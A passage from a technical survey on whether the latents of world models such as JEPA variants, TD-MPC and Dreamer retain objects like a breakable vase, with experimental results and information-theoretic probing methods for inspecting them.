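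In the corridor, a latent that records only the robot's position has a sum of zero, provided the predictor receives the action. Adding the vase's condition keeps the sum at zero, because the robot's position, the action and the vase's current condition determine the vase's next condition. But adding one bit about the wallpaper also keeps the sum at zero. If the latent has room for only one of the two, the objective does not favor the vase, which the robot can break, over the wallpaper.

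Levy and colleagues tested their account with collages of small photographs and a latent of only three numbers, so that features had to compete. In the traffic-light experiment, each collage contained two photographs and a red or green patch that served as the light. At every step, one photograph was replaced. With probability q the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. As q rose from 0 to 1, a probe could read the light more accurately, even though the light's next colour was always random.

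The light identifies the photograph to be replaced with probability (1 + q)/2. This provides 0 bits of information about the replacement when q = 0, about 0.19 bits when q = 0.5 and 1 bit when q = 1. Recording the light always adds 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. When q = 1, the information offsets that added bit, so for a model that records both photographs, keeping a completely random light adds no more uncertainty overall than keeping a pattern that never changes.

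In another experiment, the collage had four photographs in two pairs, A/B and C/D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied into the other position in the next frame. Levy and colleagues fixed the copying probabilities for A/B at 1 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. For C/D, they fixed one at 0.9 and raised the other from 0.6 to 1, which raised the average from 0.75 to 0.95. The latent shifted from representing A/B better to representing C/D better, although nothing about A/B had changed. A latent can therefore come to represent an object less well because something unrelated to it has become easier to predict.

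A model can also represent predictable features poorly because they take too much capacity to encode. Levy and colleagues enlarged the C/D group from 2 photographs to 4, 8 and 16 while keeping its average copying probability at 0.93, against 0.85 for A/B. Probe accuracy for C/D fell with each increase in all three training runs. At 16 photographs, A/B was better represented. With a weaker regulariser, this reversal happened in only one run of three, so the evidence is stronger for the drop in C/D accuracy than for the reversal.

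### Changing what survives

In the same paper, Levy and colleagues tried two ways of influencing which features survive. They first added a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of photograph C. This also made D easier to read, because C helps to predict D. At the largest weight, a probe read D almost as accurately as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D. Meanwhile, A and B became harder to read. This experiment used one training run per setting.

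The predictor also received photograph C through a separate input, with no loss term for it. When C was copied to D at least 75% of the time, D usually became easier to read from the main latent, as the theory predicts. A also became easier to read, while B mostly became harder. The theory doesn't explain this difference because it assigns a value only to A and B as a pair.

An action is also extra information for the predictor. Levy and colleagues suggest that a JEPA that receives actions should therefore favour whatever the agent affects. This would help detect side effects, but they have not tested the idea with real actions, and results from LeWorldModel give reason to doubt it.

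### A cue that decides the reward

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) presents a case where predictability and relevance conflict completely. In each 12×12-pixel image, a patch in one corner had one of two states, chosen at random at every step, while the rest of the image changed predictably. The agent earned a reward of 1 if its action matched the patch. A probe with no information would be right half the time.

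| Training objective | Probe accuracy for the patch |
|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.51 |
| JEPA with actions | 0.52 |
| JEPA with inverse dynamics, random actions | 0.52 |
| Reconstruction | 1.00 |
| JEPA with reward | 1.00 |

The latents had not collapsed, as their variation was spread over roughly 40 directions. The latent was not too small either, because when Pendharkar increased it from 16 to 1,024 coordinates, the JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. In a similar environment, a patch that stayed the same over time was perfectly readable. The cue's effect on reward made no difference to the reward-free models because they did not have to predict reward.

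Average accuracy rose to 0.77 when 2% of the steps had reward labels, and to 1.00 when 5% did.

A bisimulation metric separates states that differ only in the cue, because the same action earns different rewards in them, and merges states that differ only in the vase. A JEPA drops the random cue but can keep a vase that stands still. Removing reward from training may therefore help an inspector see the vase while making the agent worse at its job.

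Pendharkar's results also show that a predictable feature can still be lost. In another test, the agent's actions switched the patch, so a model that received the actions could in principle predict it, but the JEPA with actions still scored only 0.51. The images are tiny and artificial, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often such losses occur in natural data.

### Games where the ball disappears

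*MotionJEPA* reports the same kind of loss in a simple version of Pong, where the agent controls both bats. The latents had 192 coordinates, although six numbers were enough to give the positions and score in the game. The paper trained several models on 10 million episodes, then fitted powerful nonlinear probes to the frozen latents. In this table, an error of 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as guessing the mean.

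| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for the game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWorldModel with a stop-gradient | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.007 |
| Inverse dynamics instead of SIGReg | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The default LeWorldModel retained information about the score almost perfectly but lost information about the ball. According to these probes, it also lost the bats, although the paper's opening figure describes them as kept. An untrained encoder held usable information about all three, so training removed information about the ball that the encoder already had.

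Of everything on the screen, the score is the most like a vase, because it rarely changes and knowing it doesn't help anyone play the next point. Its survival in the latents supports the slow-feature account. But the game is deterministic, so a perfect predictor with enough past frames could predict the ball's position too. Whether a feature survives seems to depend on how easily the network can learn to predict it, and a ball that bounces off walls and bats is harder to predict than a score that rarely changes.

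The model trained on inverse dynamics, the approach Ivashkov and colleagues used in the two-dot experiment, kept only the bats. In a golf game, it kept the ball the player controls and lost the other three groups of objects probed. So it is a poor choice for seeing what the controlled object is about to hit.

MotionJEPA keeps SIGReg and adds another loss. A second encoder turns the difference between two successive images into a vector, and a small network must predict that vector from the two images' latents. The latents therefore have to record what changed, whether or not the agent caused it. The added loss helped in all three games. In latents predicted five steps ahead, though, the error for Pong's ball grew from 0.005 to 0.122, while the error for the score rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. Someone inspecting imagined latents would still see fast objects less clearly than stationary ones.

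Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* that LeWorldModel's latents can reflect the movement of an object the agent doesn't control more than that of the object it does. In their environment, one ball moves on its own and bounces off the walls, and the agent has to steer a second ball to a target without touching the first. They took pairs of images and compared the distance between their latents with the distance each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.40 for the ball that moves on its own and −0.0008 for the controlled ball.

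When the agent had to plan four steps, it reached the target only 1.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network that had to recover the objects' positions from the latent during training. This raised success to 92.4%, but it required deciding in advance which objects mattered.

The near-zero correlation shows that distance in latent space was useless for steering the ball, and LeWorldModel plans by minimising that distance. The latent could still have kept some information about the controlled ball, because a small trace of its position could survive without affecting the overall distance much. In the same paper, LeWorldModel succeeded 66.4% of the time on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, even though the correlation there was only 0.02. A probe for the ball's position would be a better test of whether the latent had lost it.

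LeWorldModel's predictor receives the agent's actions, so these results count against the suggestion that such a model favours what the agent affects. They don't refute the formula behind that suggestion. An ideal predictor that knows the actions and has seen enough frames can predict both balls, so the formula implies no strong preference for either.

### Distractors at the edge of the picture

In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) tested distractors that move but are easy to predict. They trained the models on images with added coloured rectangles that slid along the image edges at constant speed without covering the task. Two rectangles were enough to ruin LeWorldModel's performance on some tasks. The table gives the share of trials in which each model reached its goal.

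| Task | LeWorldModel, no rectangles | LeWorldModel, two rectangles | CF-JEPA, two rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with a thin arm | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Move a cube | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Navigate two rooms | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

For the reaching task, Byrd and colleagues also trained a decoder on the frozen latents. It could not reconstruct the arm at all from LeWorldModel's latents, even when the test images had no rectangles. The number of directions over which the latents varied fell from about 48 to about 2, so the rectangles did more than take up part of the latent space. SIGReg, which is meant to keep the latents spread out, largely failed to do so.

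CF-JEPA divides the latent into a controllable part with 128 coordinates and an uncontrollable part with 64. Only the predictor for the controllable part receives the action, and an inverse-dynamics loss trains that part to encode the action's effects. Another loss penalises information about the action in the uncontrollable part. The planner uses only the controllable part. The decoder could reconstruct the arm well from the controllable part but only blurrily from the uncontrollable part. The design has a drawback, since CF-JEPA scored only 0.61 on the reaching task without rectangles.

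To predict that the robot will break the vase, this model would have to record the vase in the controllable part, because the predictor for the uncontrollable part isn't given the robot's next action. A person walking past would belong in the uncontrollable part, which the planner ignores. Byrd and colleagues assume that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part, but say this fails when, for example, a person works next to the robot. Someone inspecting such a model should probe both parts of the latent.

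### How much of this applies to TD-MPC?

TD-MPC uses the same next-latent loss as these models, but it also has reward and value heads, which should preserve information about the objects that reward depends on. Pendharkar's model recovered the cue with reward labels on a few per cent of its steps, and TD-MPC has a reward for every step. It would be surprising if a TD-MPC agent trained to play Pong lost information about the ball the way LeWorldModel did.

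TD-MPC also has no regulariser that forces it to use its whole latent. With SIGReg, a JEPA's embeddings must vary along every coordinate, and encoding stationary objects is an easy way to meet that requirement. Because TD-MPC can leave part of its latent unused, information about wallpaper is less likely to displace information about the robot, but TD-MPC also lacks this pressure to encode the vase.

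The set-level account gives one reason the latent might keep the vase anyway. Like the loss for reconstructing photograph C, the reward head forces certain features into the latent, which favours other features linked to them. In the corridor, TD-MPC needs the robot's position to predict reward, and the position helps to predict when the vase will break. Side effects will often have this structure, because the actions that earn an agent its reward also cause them. However, the derivation assumes that a regulariser fixes the latent's entropy, and TD-MPC has no such regulariser. Encoding a vase that breaks once in a long run would also improve the predictions very little.

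Pendharkar's experiments suggest the opposite. They included a patch that the agent could switch but that had no effect on reward, so it belongs in the same category as the vase. The JEPA trained with reward scored 0.51 on the patch, no better than chance. It would probably score higher on a vase, because a vase mostly stays as it is, while the patch kept changing under random actions.

In the toy model of TD-MPC, the stop-gradient let irrelevant features survive from the encoder's initial weights. This fits the Pong results, where LeWorldModel with a stop-gradient kept about as much information about the ball as an untrained encoder. But *MotionJEPA* also tested a game in which the agent controls a dinosaur that jumps over cactuses. The error for the dinosaur's position was 0.116 with an untrained encoder and 1.002 after training with a stop-gradient, so training erased information about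 the agent's own character. SIGReg may have caused that loss by rewarding the model for filling its latent with slower features, in which case TD-MPC would be less prone to it. The comparison did not include a stop-gradient and a reward head without SIGReg, which is the combination closest to TD-MPC.

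## Does reconstructing pixels preserve what the reward ignores?

A reconstruction objective requires the latent to record the vase, regardless of the reward or how predictable the vase is. This is why Pendharkar's reconstructing model kept the random cue that the JEPA lost. But a reconstruction loss measures error pixel by pixel, so it favours large objects that stand out from their background.

### Dreamer's loss

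Dreamer's latent has two parts. The first, h, is a running memory that a network updates from the previous latent and action. The second, z, is a sample from a distribution that the encoder computes from h and the current image. A separate dynamics predictor estimates the distribution of z from h alone, which lets Dreamer predict future latents without images.

Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, write out the loss of DreamerV3, the family's third version. At each step it is a weighted sum of three terms:

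- prediction: −ln p(o | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z), where o is the image, r the reward and c whether the episode continues;
- dynamics: max(1, KL), which trains the predictor to match the encoder;
- representation: the same max(1, KL), which trains the encoder to be predictable.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for z is from the predicted one, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) reports a weight of 1 for the dynamics term and 0.1 for the representation term.

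The image part of the prediction term doesn't involve the reward. If the decoder treats every colour value as a Gaussian with variance 1, −ln p(o | h, z) is half the sum of the squared errors, plus a constant. The image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, scaled from 0 to 1. If the vase covers 8 × 8 pixels and breaking it changes each value there by 0.3, reconstructing it in the wrong condition adds ½ × 192 × 0.3² ≈ 8.6 nats to the loss. By the same formula, predicting a reward of 0 when the true reward is 1 adds 0.5 nats. The error about the vase therefore adds about 17 times as much to the loss as the error about the reward.

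This pressure acts on latents that the encoder computes from real images. For imagined latents, Dreamer relies on the dynamics term to carry the vase's condition forward, and that term doesn't correct small errors. Suppose everything else in the corridor is predictable, but the predictor gives the vase only a 50% chance of breaking when the robot drives through it. When the vase breaks, the KL is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. This is below the threshold of 1, so neither KL term corrects the prediction. Correction starts only when the predicted probability of the true outcome falls below e⁻¹ ≈ 37%. A single imagined future might therefore show an intact vase in cell 2, even though the latent of every real image recorded its condition correctly. In a busier scene, other surprises would usually push the KL above 1 and restore the correction.

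### Four pixels out of 4,096

An object of 2 × 2 pixels covers 4 of the image's 4,096 pixels, about 0.1%. If it is white on a black background, leaving it out adds ½ × 12 × 1² = 6 nats to the reconstruction loss. An error of only 0.031 in every other colour value adds the same amount. A slight improvement in the background can therefore reduce the loss as much as drawing the object.

Contrast matters even more than area, because the loss squares it. If the object differs from its background by 0.1 instead of 1, leaving it out adds 0.06 nats to the loss, as much as a background error of about 0.003.

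Drawing an object in the wrong place produces twice the reconstruction error of leaving it out, because the pixels are wrong both where the object should be and where it was drawn. If the latent records the position only vaguely, the decoder minimizes its expected error by drawing a faint smear. This may explain some of the blurred objects in the Atari screens that Guei and colleagues decoded.

A latent with limited capacity may drop the object. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear and the latent has one coordinate to spare. They reduce the error most by using it to record whatever makes the pixels vary most. An object that is present in half of the images contributes a variance of 12 × 0.25 = 3. A lamp that changes the brightness of the whole image, with a standard deviation of 0.05, contributes 12,288 × 0.05² ≈ 31, so the coordinate would record the lamp instead of the object. A larger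 latent can hold both, but in a real scene shadows, textures and camera movement also take up capacity.

Dreamer's representation term penalizes information that the dynamics can't predict. Suppose the small object jumps at random between 1,024 places, one for each 2 × 2 square in the image. Recording its place adds ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats to the KL. With a weight of 0.1, this adds about 0.69 to the loss, assuming that other unpredictable information already takes the KL past the first nat, which isn't penalized. For a white object on black, recording the place still lowers the total loss, because it reduces the image error by 6 nats. For an object of contrast c the reduction is 6c², so below a contrast of about 0.34 the encoder does better to ignore the object. This threshold depends on the variance we assumed for the decoder. The penalty is much smaller for a vase that stands still, because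 h can carry information about it from one step to the next.

### Small objects in trained models

Morihira and colleagues tested this weakness by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks. For example, they reduced the ball in a ball-and-cup task to a twelfth of its size and the target for a two-jointed arm to a third. Their method, R2-Dreamer, replaces Dreamer's decoder with a different loss. A linear projection turns the latent into a list of numbers, and each number must correlate with one coordinate of the encoder's image features and no others. This loss doesn't add up errors over pixels, so a large background has no built-in advantage.

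R2-Dreamer and DreamerV3 performed about equally well with objects of normal size, but R2-Dreamer did much better when the objects were shrunk. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since DreamerV3 ran on its developers' code and R2-Dreamer on a reimplementation. It also measured returns, not the contents of the latents. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on a decoder to preserve small objects in the latents. All the shrunken objects mattered to the task, so DreamerV3's reward loss also provided a training signal for encoding them. For a small object that the reward ignores, the only such signal comes from reconstructing its few pixels.

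Zhang's probes of IRIS and DIAMOND come closer to the question, because they measured what the models' internal representations held. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, then predicts the next tokens. That leaves 16 × 9 = 144 bits for an image that takes 98,304 bits uncompressed. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang obtained these R² values for Breakout, using the best layer of each model:

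| Representation and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| IRIS, two-layer network | 0.91 | 0.59 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| DIAMOND, two-layer network | 0.91 | 0.63 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

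The score has little or no effect on later rewards, and IRIS preserved it almost perfectly through severe compression, as we would expect from a reconstruction objective. This is a fairly easy case, though, because a linear probe can also recover the score from the raw pixels. The score rises as bricks disappear, so the probe may be using the large wall of bricks instead of the digits.

Both models recorded the ball less well than the paddle, although the player needs both. This fits the bias towards large objects, as does the result for Pong, where the ball's R² was at least 0.95 in both models. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the ball's vertical position was much harder to read than its horizontal position, and the ball's size is the same for both.

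IRIS's predictions also depended less on the ball than on the paddle. When Zhang shifted the model's hidden states along the direction the probe had found for the paddle, the predictions changed about 16 times as much as for an equal shift along the ball's direction.

LeWorldModel lost the ball in another version of Pong, but tuning alone recovered most of the ball's position there, so comparing that result with these can't show how much the decoder contributed.

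### With and without a decoder

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same probe to both kinds of model in *Underwater C³-JEPA*. They built a world model for an underwater vehicle that grips sunken objects and compared it with a LeWorldModel trained from scratch on the same simulated camera recordings and control signals.

| Average probe error | C³-JEPA | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the gripper's joints | 4.90° | 9.81° |
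| Relative position of the target | 0.60 m | 0.79 m |
| Heading of the target | 6.50° | 13.82° |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a purely latent objective discards much of the visual information that manipulation needs. The difference in the probes is large, but reconstruction is only one of several possible causes. C³-JEPA reconstructs features from DINOv3 rather than pixels. DINOv3 is a large pretrained image encoder that also supplies C³-JEPA's input. C³-JEPA's latent has separate slots for separate objects, and during training, rough masks mark the target and the gripper, the same two objects that the probes test.

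Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the slots match objects largely because of the masks. Without masks, the model reconstructed the features better, with an error of 0.0157 instead of 0.0186, but its slots no longer matched the objects. The overlap score for the target fell from 0.90 to 0.09, where 1 means that slot and object overlap perfectly. The latents learned without masks might still have held the objects' positions in some other form, since overlap only measures how the model divides the scene.

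*ALPS* (2026) varies the training losses more directly, in an image encoder meant for world models. It kept a contrastive loss in every version and removed other losses one at a time, including reconstruction and image captioning. Removing reconstruction lowered the error of probes for the state of the scene by 8.5%, and removing captioning lowered it by 4.3%. The paper interprets this as competition for capacity. But without reconstruction, the error in redrawing the image was 72% to 78% higher. The encoder had evidently lost visual detail that the state probes didn't test, which could include a vase that nobody thought to probe for.

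These runs used a tenth of the normal first-stage training schedule, so the balance might change with longer training. They also don't show what would happen in a model with a reward loss, or in one without the contrastive loss.

In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for robot manipulation with and without a decoder. The full model follows LeWorldModel's design but adds a decoder trained to reconstruct the camera images from every predicted latent. They used the world model to train a small policy that corrects the actions of a larger, frozen one. The small policy improved more when the world model had been trained with the decoder, and they suggest that reconstruction preserves information useful for learning a policy.

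They also report that LeWorldModel itself planned better without a decoder. They think the two results are compatible because a planner may benefit from a compact latent while a policy needs more detail. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't probe the latents for particular objects, so the extra information may all have been relevant to the task.

For inspecting plans, this model's more useful feature is its image loss on predicted latents, including those several predictions ahead. Dreamer applies its image loss only to latents that aren't predicted. Tang and colleagues compared their model with a version trained on one-step predictions, also with an image loss. They ran both for 100 steps and measured the decoded images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher values mean a closer match. At the end, the one-step version scored 15.5 decibels and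 theirs scored 25.2, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 17% and 5.5% of the brightness range. An image loss on the current step therefore doesn't guarantee clear decoded images many steps ahead.

PSNR has the same bias towards large areas as the loss. If a 64 × 64 reconstruction were perfect except for a missing white 2 × 2 object on a black background, it would score about 30 decibels, which is better than either model. A high PSNR therefore doesn't show that the reconstruction has kept small objects.

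Decoder-free models can also keep much of the visible scene. Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Predictions from a linear probe had a correlation of 0.986 with the block's true position and 0.902 with its true angle. A nonlinear probe raised the correlation for angle to 0.990. A decoder trained afterwards could redraw the scene, though it lost finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, in imagined sequences of a robot arm.

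A pixel loss may make more difference for colour. Maes and colleagues changed an object's colour in the middle of a recording and measured how far the next latent was from the prediction. The colour change increased this distance only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant, whereas moving objects to random places caused a clear jump. If a colour change hardly affects the latent, a probe may struggle to detect a dark spill on a carpet. A reconstruction loss would include that change at every pixel of the stain.

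### What the background costs

A good reason to remove the decoder is that it also preserves unwanted details. Kim and colleagues put driving videos in the background of six simulated control tasks, and DreamerV3 failed on all of them. The videos filled much of the image and kept changing, so the model had to use its latent to encode traffic. Earlier tests of DBC had shown the same weakness in models that reconstruct images.

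In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) ran a harsher test, with a new random background image at every step. DreamerV3's average return over six tasks fell from 777 with plain backgrounds to 397. Anything the latent records about these changing backgrounds is useless by the next step, yet the image loss still encourages the model to record it.

Removing the decoder doesn't solve the problem by itself. TD-MPC2 also did poorly with the driving videos. Kim and colleagues suspect that chance correlations between the video and the reward disturbed its value estimates, but they didn't test this. When Morihira and colleagues removed Dreamer's decoder without replacing it, Dreamer performed poorly even on standard tasks. Reward alone is often too weak a signal to train an image encoder, which is why Dreamer has a decoder.

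In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) replaces Dreamer's decoder with an objective that makes sequences of latents and actions informative about small patches of future images. The model needs to record whatever helps predict those patches, but it doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. Information about a vase that stays in view could help with that prediction whether or not the vase affects the reward.

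### Filtered reconstruction

Other researchers keep the decoder but have it reconstruct less of the image. In Segmentation Dreamer, by Kim and colleagues, a person chooses the objects that matter to the task, a mask marks their pixels, and the decoder reconstructs only those pixels. Given exact masks from the simulator, the method performed about as well with driving videos in the background as DreamerV3 did without them. It also solved a task with rare rewards that no other tested method solved.

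If the mask for the corridor includes only the robot, no loss trains the latent to record the vase. The latent may still record it, because the encoder receives the whole image. In one variant, the encoder received only the masked image, so the latent could not record the vase.

People can also misjudge what matters to the task. On Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged robot runs across a plain, Segmentation Dreamer did worse than DreamerV3 without distractors. Kim and colleagues think this happened because their mask included the robot's body but left out the ground, which affects how its feet make contact. People could easily overlook a vase in the same way.

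Errors in automatic masks have a similar effect. When the segmentation model missed part of a robot, a simple version of the method learned to leave that part out. Ignoring the loss at pixels where two mask predictions disagreed raised the average return on Cheetah Run from 486 to 619.

TaskSense learns its filter instead. It divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and gives each cell an attention value between 0 and 1. It multiplies the pixels by these values and encodes the weighted image, which is all the decoder has to reproduce. One loss keeps the attention values low. Another, based on inverse dynamics, encourages attention to whatever helps infer the robot's last action.

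Dimming an ignored object sharply reduces its effect on the image loss, because the loss squares the dimmed contrast. If our 8 × 8-pixel vase fills a cell with an attention value of 0.1, the loss from drawing it in the wrong condition falls from 8.6 nats to 0.086. TaskSense also computes attention from the previous latent, before it processes the new image. When the vase breaks, the change can't raise the attention value in that step, so the encoder receives only a dim version of it.

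On Cheetah Run, the attention focused on the robot's legs and suppressed the rest of the scene, including the robot's own torso. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat "relevant to control" and "relevant to the task" as the same thing. Their method, TaskSense, achieved an average return of 490 with random backgrounds, compared with DreamerV3's 397, but with plain backgrounds it scored 708 to DreamerV3's 777. They describe the two methods as matched on the standard tasks. This overstates TaskSense's performance, since it scored 474 on Walker Run and DreamerV3 scored 724.

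RePo, which Kim and colleagues also tested, drops reconstruction entirely. It trains the latent to carry as much information as possible about future rewards and as little as possible about the observations. Recording the vase adds information about the observations but none about future rewards, so RePo penalises it, as bisimulation does. RePo's returns were competitive on some tasks, but it did poorly when rewards were rare.

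TIA, also in that comparison, preserves information about the vase much better. It trains two latents, one for what the reward depends on and one for everything else, and reconstructs the full image from both together. The vase therefore has to be encoded in at least one of them, and an inspector could probe the second latent even if the policy used only the first. In practice, TIA needed careful tuning, and sometimes one of its latents captured everything.

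Someone who thinks of the vase in advance can also protect it by including it in a mask. Kim and colleagues needed between one and ten labelled images per task to adapt their segmentation models, so adding another object should take little work. The vase would then carry more weight in the reconstruction loss than it does in ordinary Dreamer, because an 8 × 8-pixel vase makes up 1.6% of the full image but 16% of a mask that covers 400 pixels.

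## How can a probe show that an object is missing from a latent?

Suppose we fit a probe for the vase to a trained world model and it does no better than guessing. The latent may hold no information about the vase. But the probe may also be too simple to read it, or the model may record the vase in the latents of real images and lose it in imagined ones. If the probe succeeds, we still don't know whether the planner uses the information. Ideal tests would give these results in the four cases:

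| Information about the vase | Linear probe, encoded latents | Nonlinear probe, encoded latents | Nonlinear probe, imagined latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | fails | fails | fails |
| Present but not linearly readable | fails | succeeds | succeeds if the dynamics preserve it |
| Present in encoded latents, lost in imagined ones | usually succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Present in both, unused by the planner | usually succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

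The case in the last row helps someone inspecting a plan, because they can read the vase's condition even though it doesn't affect the planner's reward.

### What no probe can recover

A probe's answer Ŷ depends on the vase's condition Y only through the latent Z. The data processing inequality states that in such a chain

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Z),

where I is the mutual information. If the latent is independent of the vase, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. A larger probe, more labels or a decoder trained afterwards can't change that.

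The same inequality applies earlier in the chain. The encoder can't add information about the vase that the image lacks. The dynamics compute an imagined latent from the starting latent and the actions, so they can't restore what the encoder dropped. But the actions can carry information about the vase. If the robot leaves cell 0 only when the vase is intact, an imagined latent that records only movement still reveals the vase's condition. A test of the dynamics should therefore use actions chosen independently of the vase's condition.

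The inequality gives only a lower bound on the information in the latent, so a failed probe doesn't show that the latent holds no more than the probe found. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can. It also points out that, under a mild assumption, a language model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence itself does.

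The assumption is roughly that different sentences get different representations, and image encoders can meet a similar assumption about images. An encoder that gave each image its own serial number would keep all the information about the vase, but in a form nobody could use. A trained network is also unlikely to give two different images exactly the same latent. Total information is therefore the wrong measure for checking whether the vase is missing, because it fully counts even information stored in the tenth decimal place of the latent.

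### What a limited probe can read

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure instead what a specified class of predictors can extract. Let 𝒱 be that class, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after reading the latent is

H_𝒱(Y | Z) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[ −log f(Y | Z) ],

where f(Y | Z) is the probability that the probe gives to the true answer. The usable information is

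I_𝒱(Z → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | Z),

the reduction from what the same class can achieve without the latent. If the vase is equally often intact and broken, a perfect probe has 1 bit of usable information. If the latent is independent of the vase, every class has zero.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much total information as the plain text, though a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. When the predictor class 𝒱 contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the quantity being predicted. An R² from a linear probe therefore measures usable information only for that class.

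*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total but low usable information about a property if it encodes that property in a highly nonlinear form. Suppose the corridor's wallpaper is equally likely to be light (u = 1) or dark (u = −1), whether the vase is intact (y = 1) or broken (y = −1). A latent with coordinates u and uy determines the vase's condition exactly, because their product is y. But neither coordinate correlates with y, so the best linear probe has an R² of zero. A small nonlinear network could learn to multiply the coordinates and recover y.

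A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple classes of probe, the gap between measured and true usable information shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. More flexible classes generally need more examples, so a large network trained on a few hundred labels can fail even when the information is easy to decode from the latent.

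### A high score without the vase

Suppose 80% of runs start with an intact vase, every run starts with the robot in cell 0, and the latent records only the robot's position. While the robot is in cell 0 or 1, the best probe always predicts "intact" and is right 80% of the time. When the robot is in cell 2, the probe predicts "broken" and is always right, because the vase either started broken or was broken by the robot on its way there.

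If a run lasts ten steps, with one step each in cells 0 and 1 and eight in cell 2, the probe's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 100% = 96%. Always answering "broken" would score 84%, so the probe beats that baseline by 12 points even though the latent has no separate record of the vase.

In ordinary runs, this probe would give correct warnings about cell 2. But it would still report a broken vase if the owner had put the vase in a cupboard. It also couldn't distinguish a plan that breaks an intact vase from the same plan carried out when the vase is already broken, and only the first is worth stopping.

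*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this kind of giveaway by training one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the representation, then subtracting the first score from the second. In the corridor, the baseline is the robot's position. The position-only latent adds nothing to it, so both probes score 96% and the difference is zero.

Their method also avoids the opposite error of overlooking information that a latent does hold. A latent that recorded the vase's condition in cells 0 and 1 but nothing in cell 2 might score below the position baseline, even though it holds exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this error in ELMo, an early language model. When they compared each layer with a baseline of the word's identity, the first layer appeared to hold 0.04 bits more information about parts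 of speech than the second. Conditioning on the word's identity halved that gap.

On these ordinary runs, a latent that recorded the vase perfectly would score 100%, only 4 points above the position-only latent. The test becomes much more sensitive if the experimenter places an intact vase in half the images at each position. The position-only latent then scores 50%, while the perfect one still scores 100%.

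### A trace lost in noise

A probe can also fail because the latent holds only a faint trace of the object. Suppose a broken vase reduces the reward by 0.01 per step, so the bisimulation metric places the intact and broken states 0.01 apart. Suppose also that the two states are equally likely and lie at −0.005 and 0.005 along one direction of the latent. Lighting, camera noise and training error add random variation along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.01.

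The vase then contributes a variance of 0.005² = 0.000025 and the noise contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so a linear probe can explain at most

R² = 0.000025 / (0.000025 + 0.0001) = 0.2.

A nonlinear probe can barely improve on this, reaching at most about 0.204. The best classifier would be right about 69% of the time, which is well above chance but too unreliable for an alarm.

A probe's accuracy depends on the ratio of the separation to the noise. With no noise, a probe could read a separation of 0.01 perfectly by magnifying it. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging 100 latents with the vase in the same condition lowers the noise's standard deviation to 0.001 and raises the R² ceiling to about 0.96. But a robot about to drive into the vase may not have time to collect 100 latents.

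Researchers could measure a probe's detection limit by adding an artificial signal for the vase to latents that lack one and finding the smallest signal the probe detects. If the probe then found no vase in the unmodified latents, that would rule out any stronger trace of the same form, which is more useful than calling the vase "absent".

### Labels that a probe shouldn't be able to predict

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

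| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
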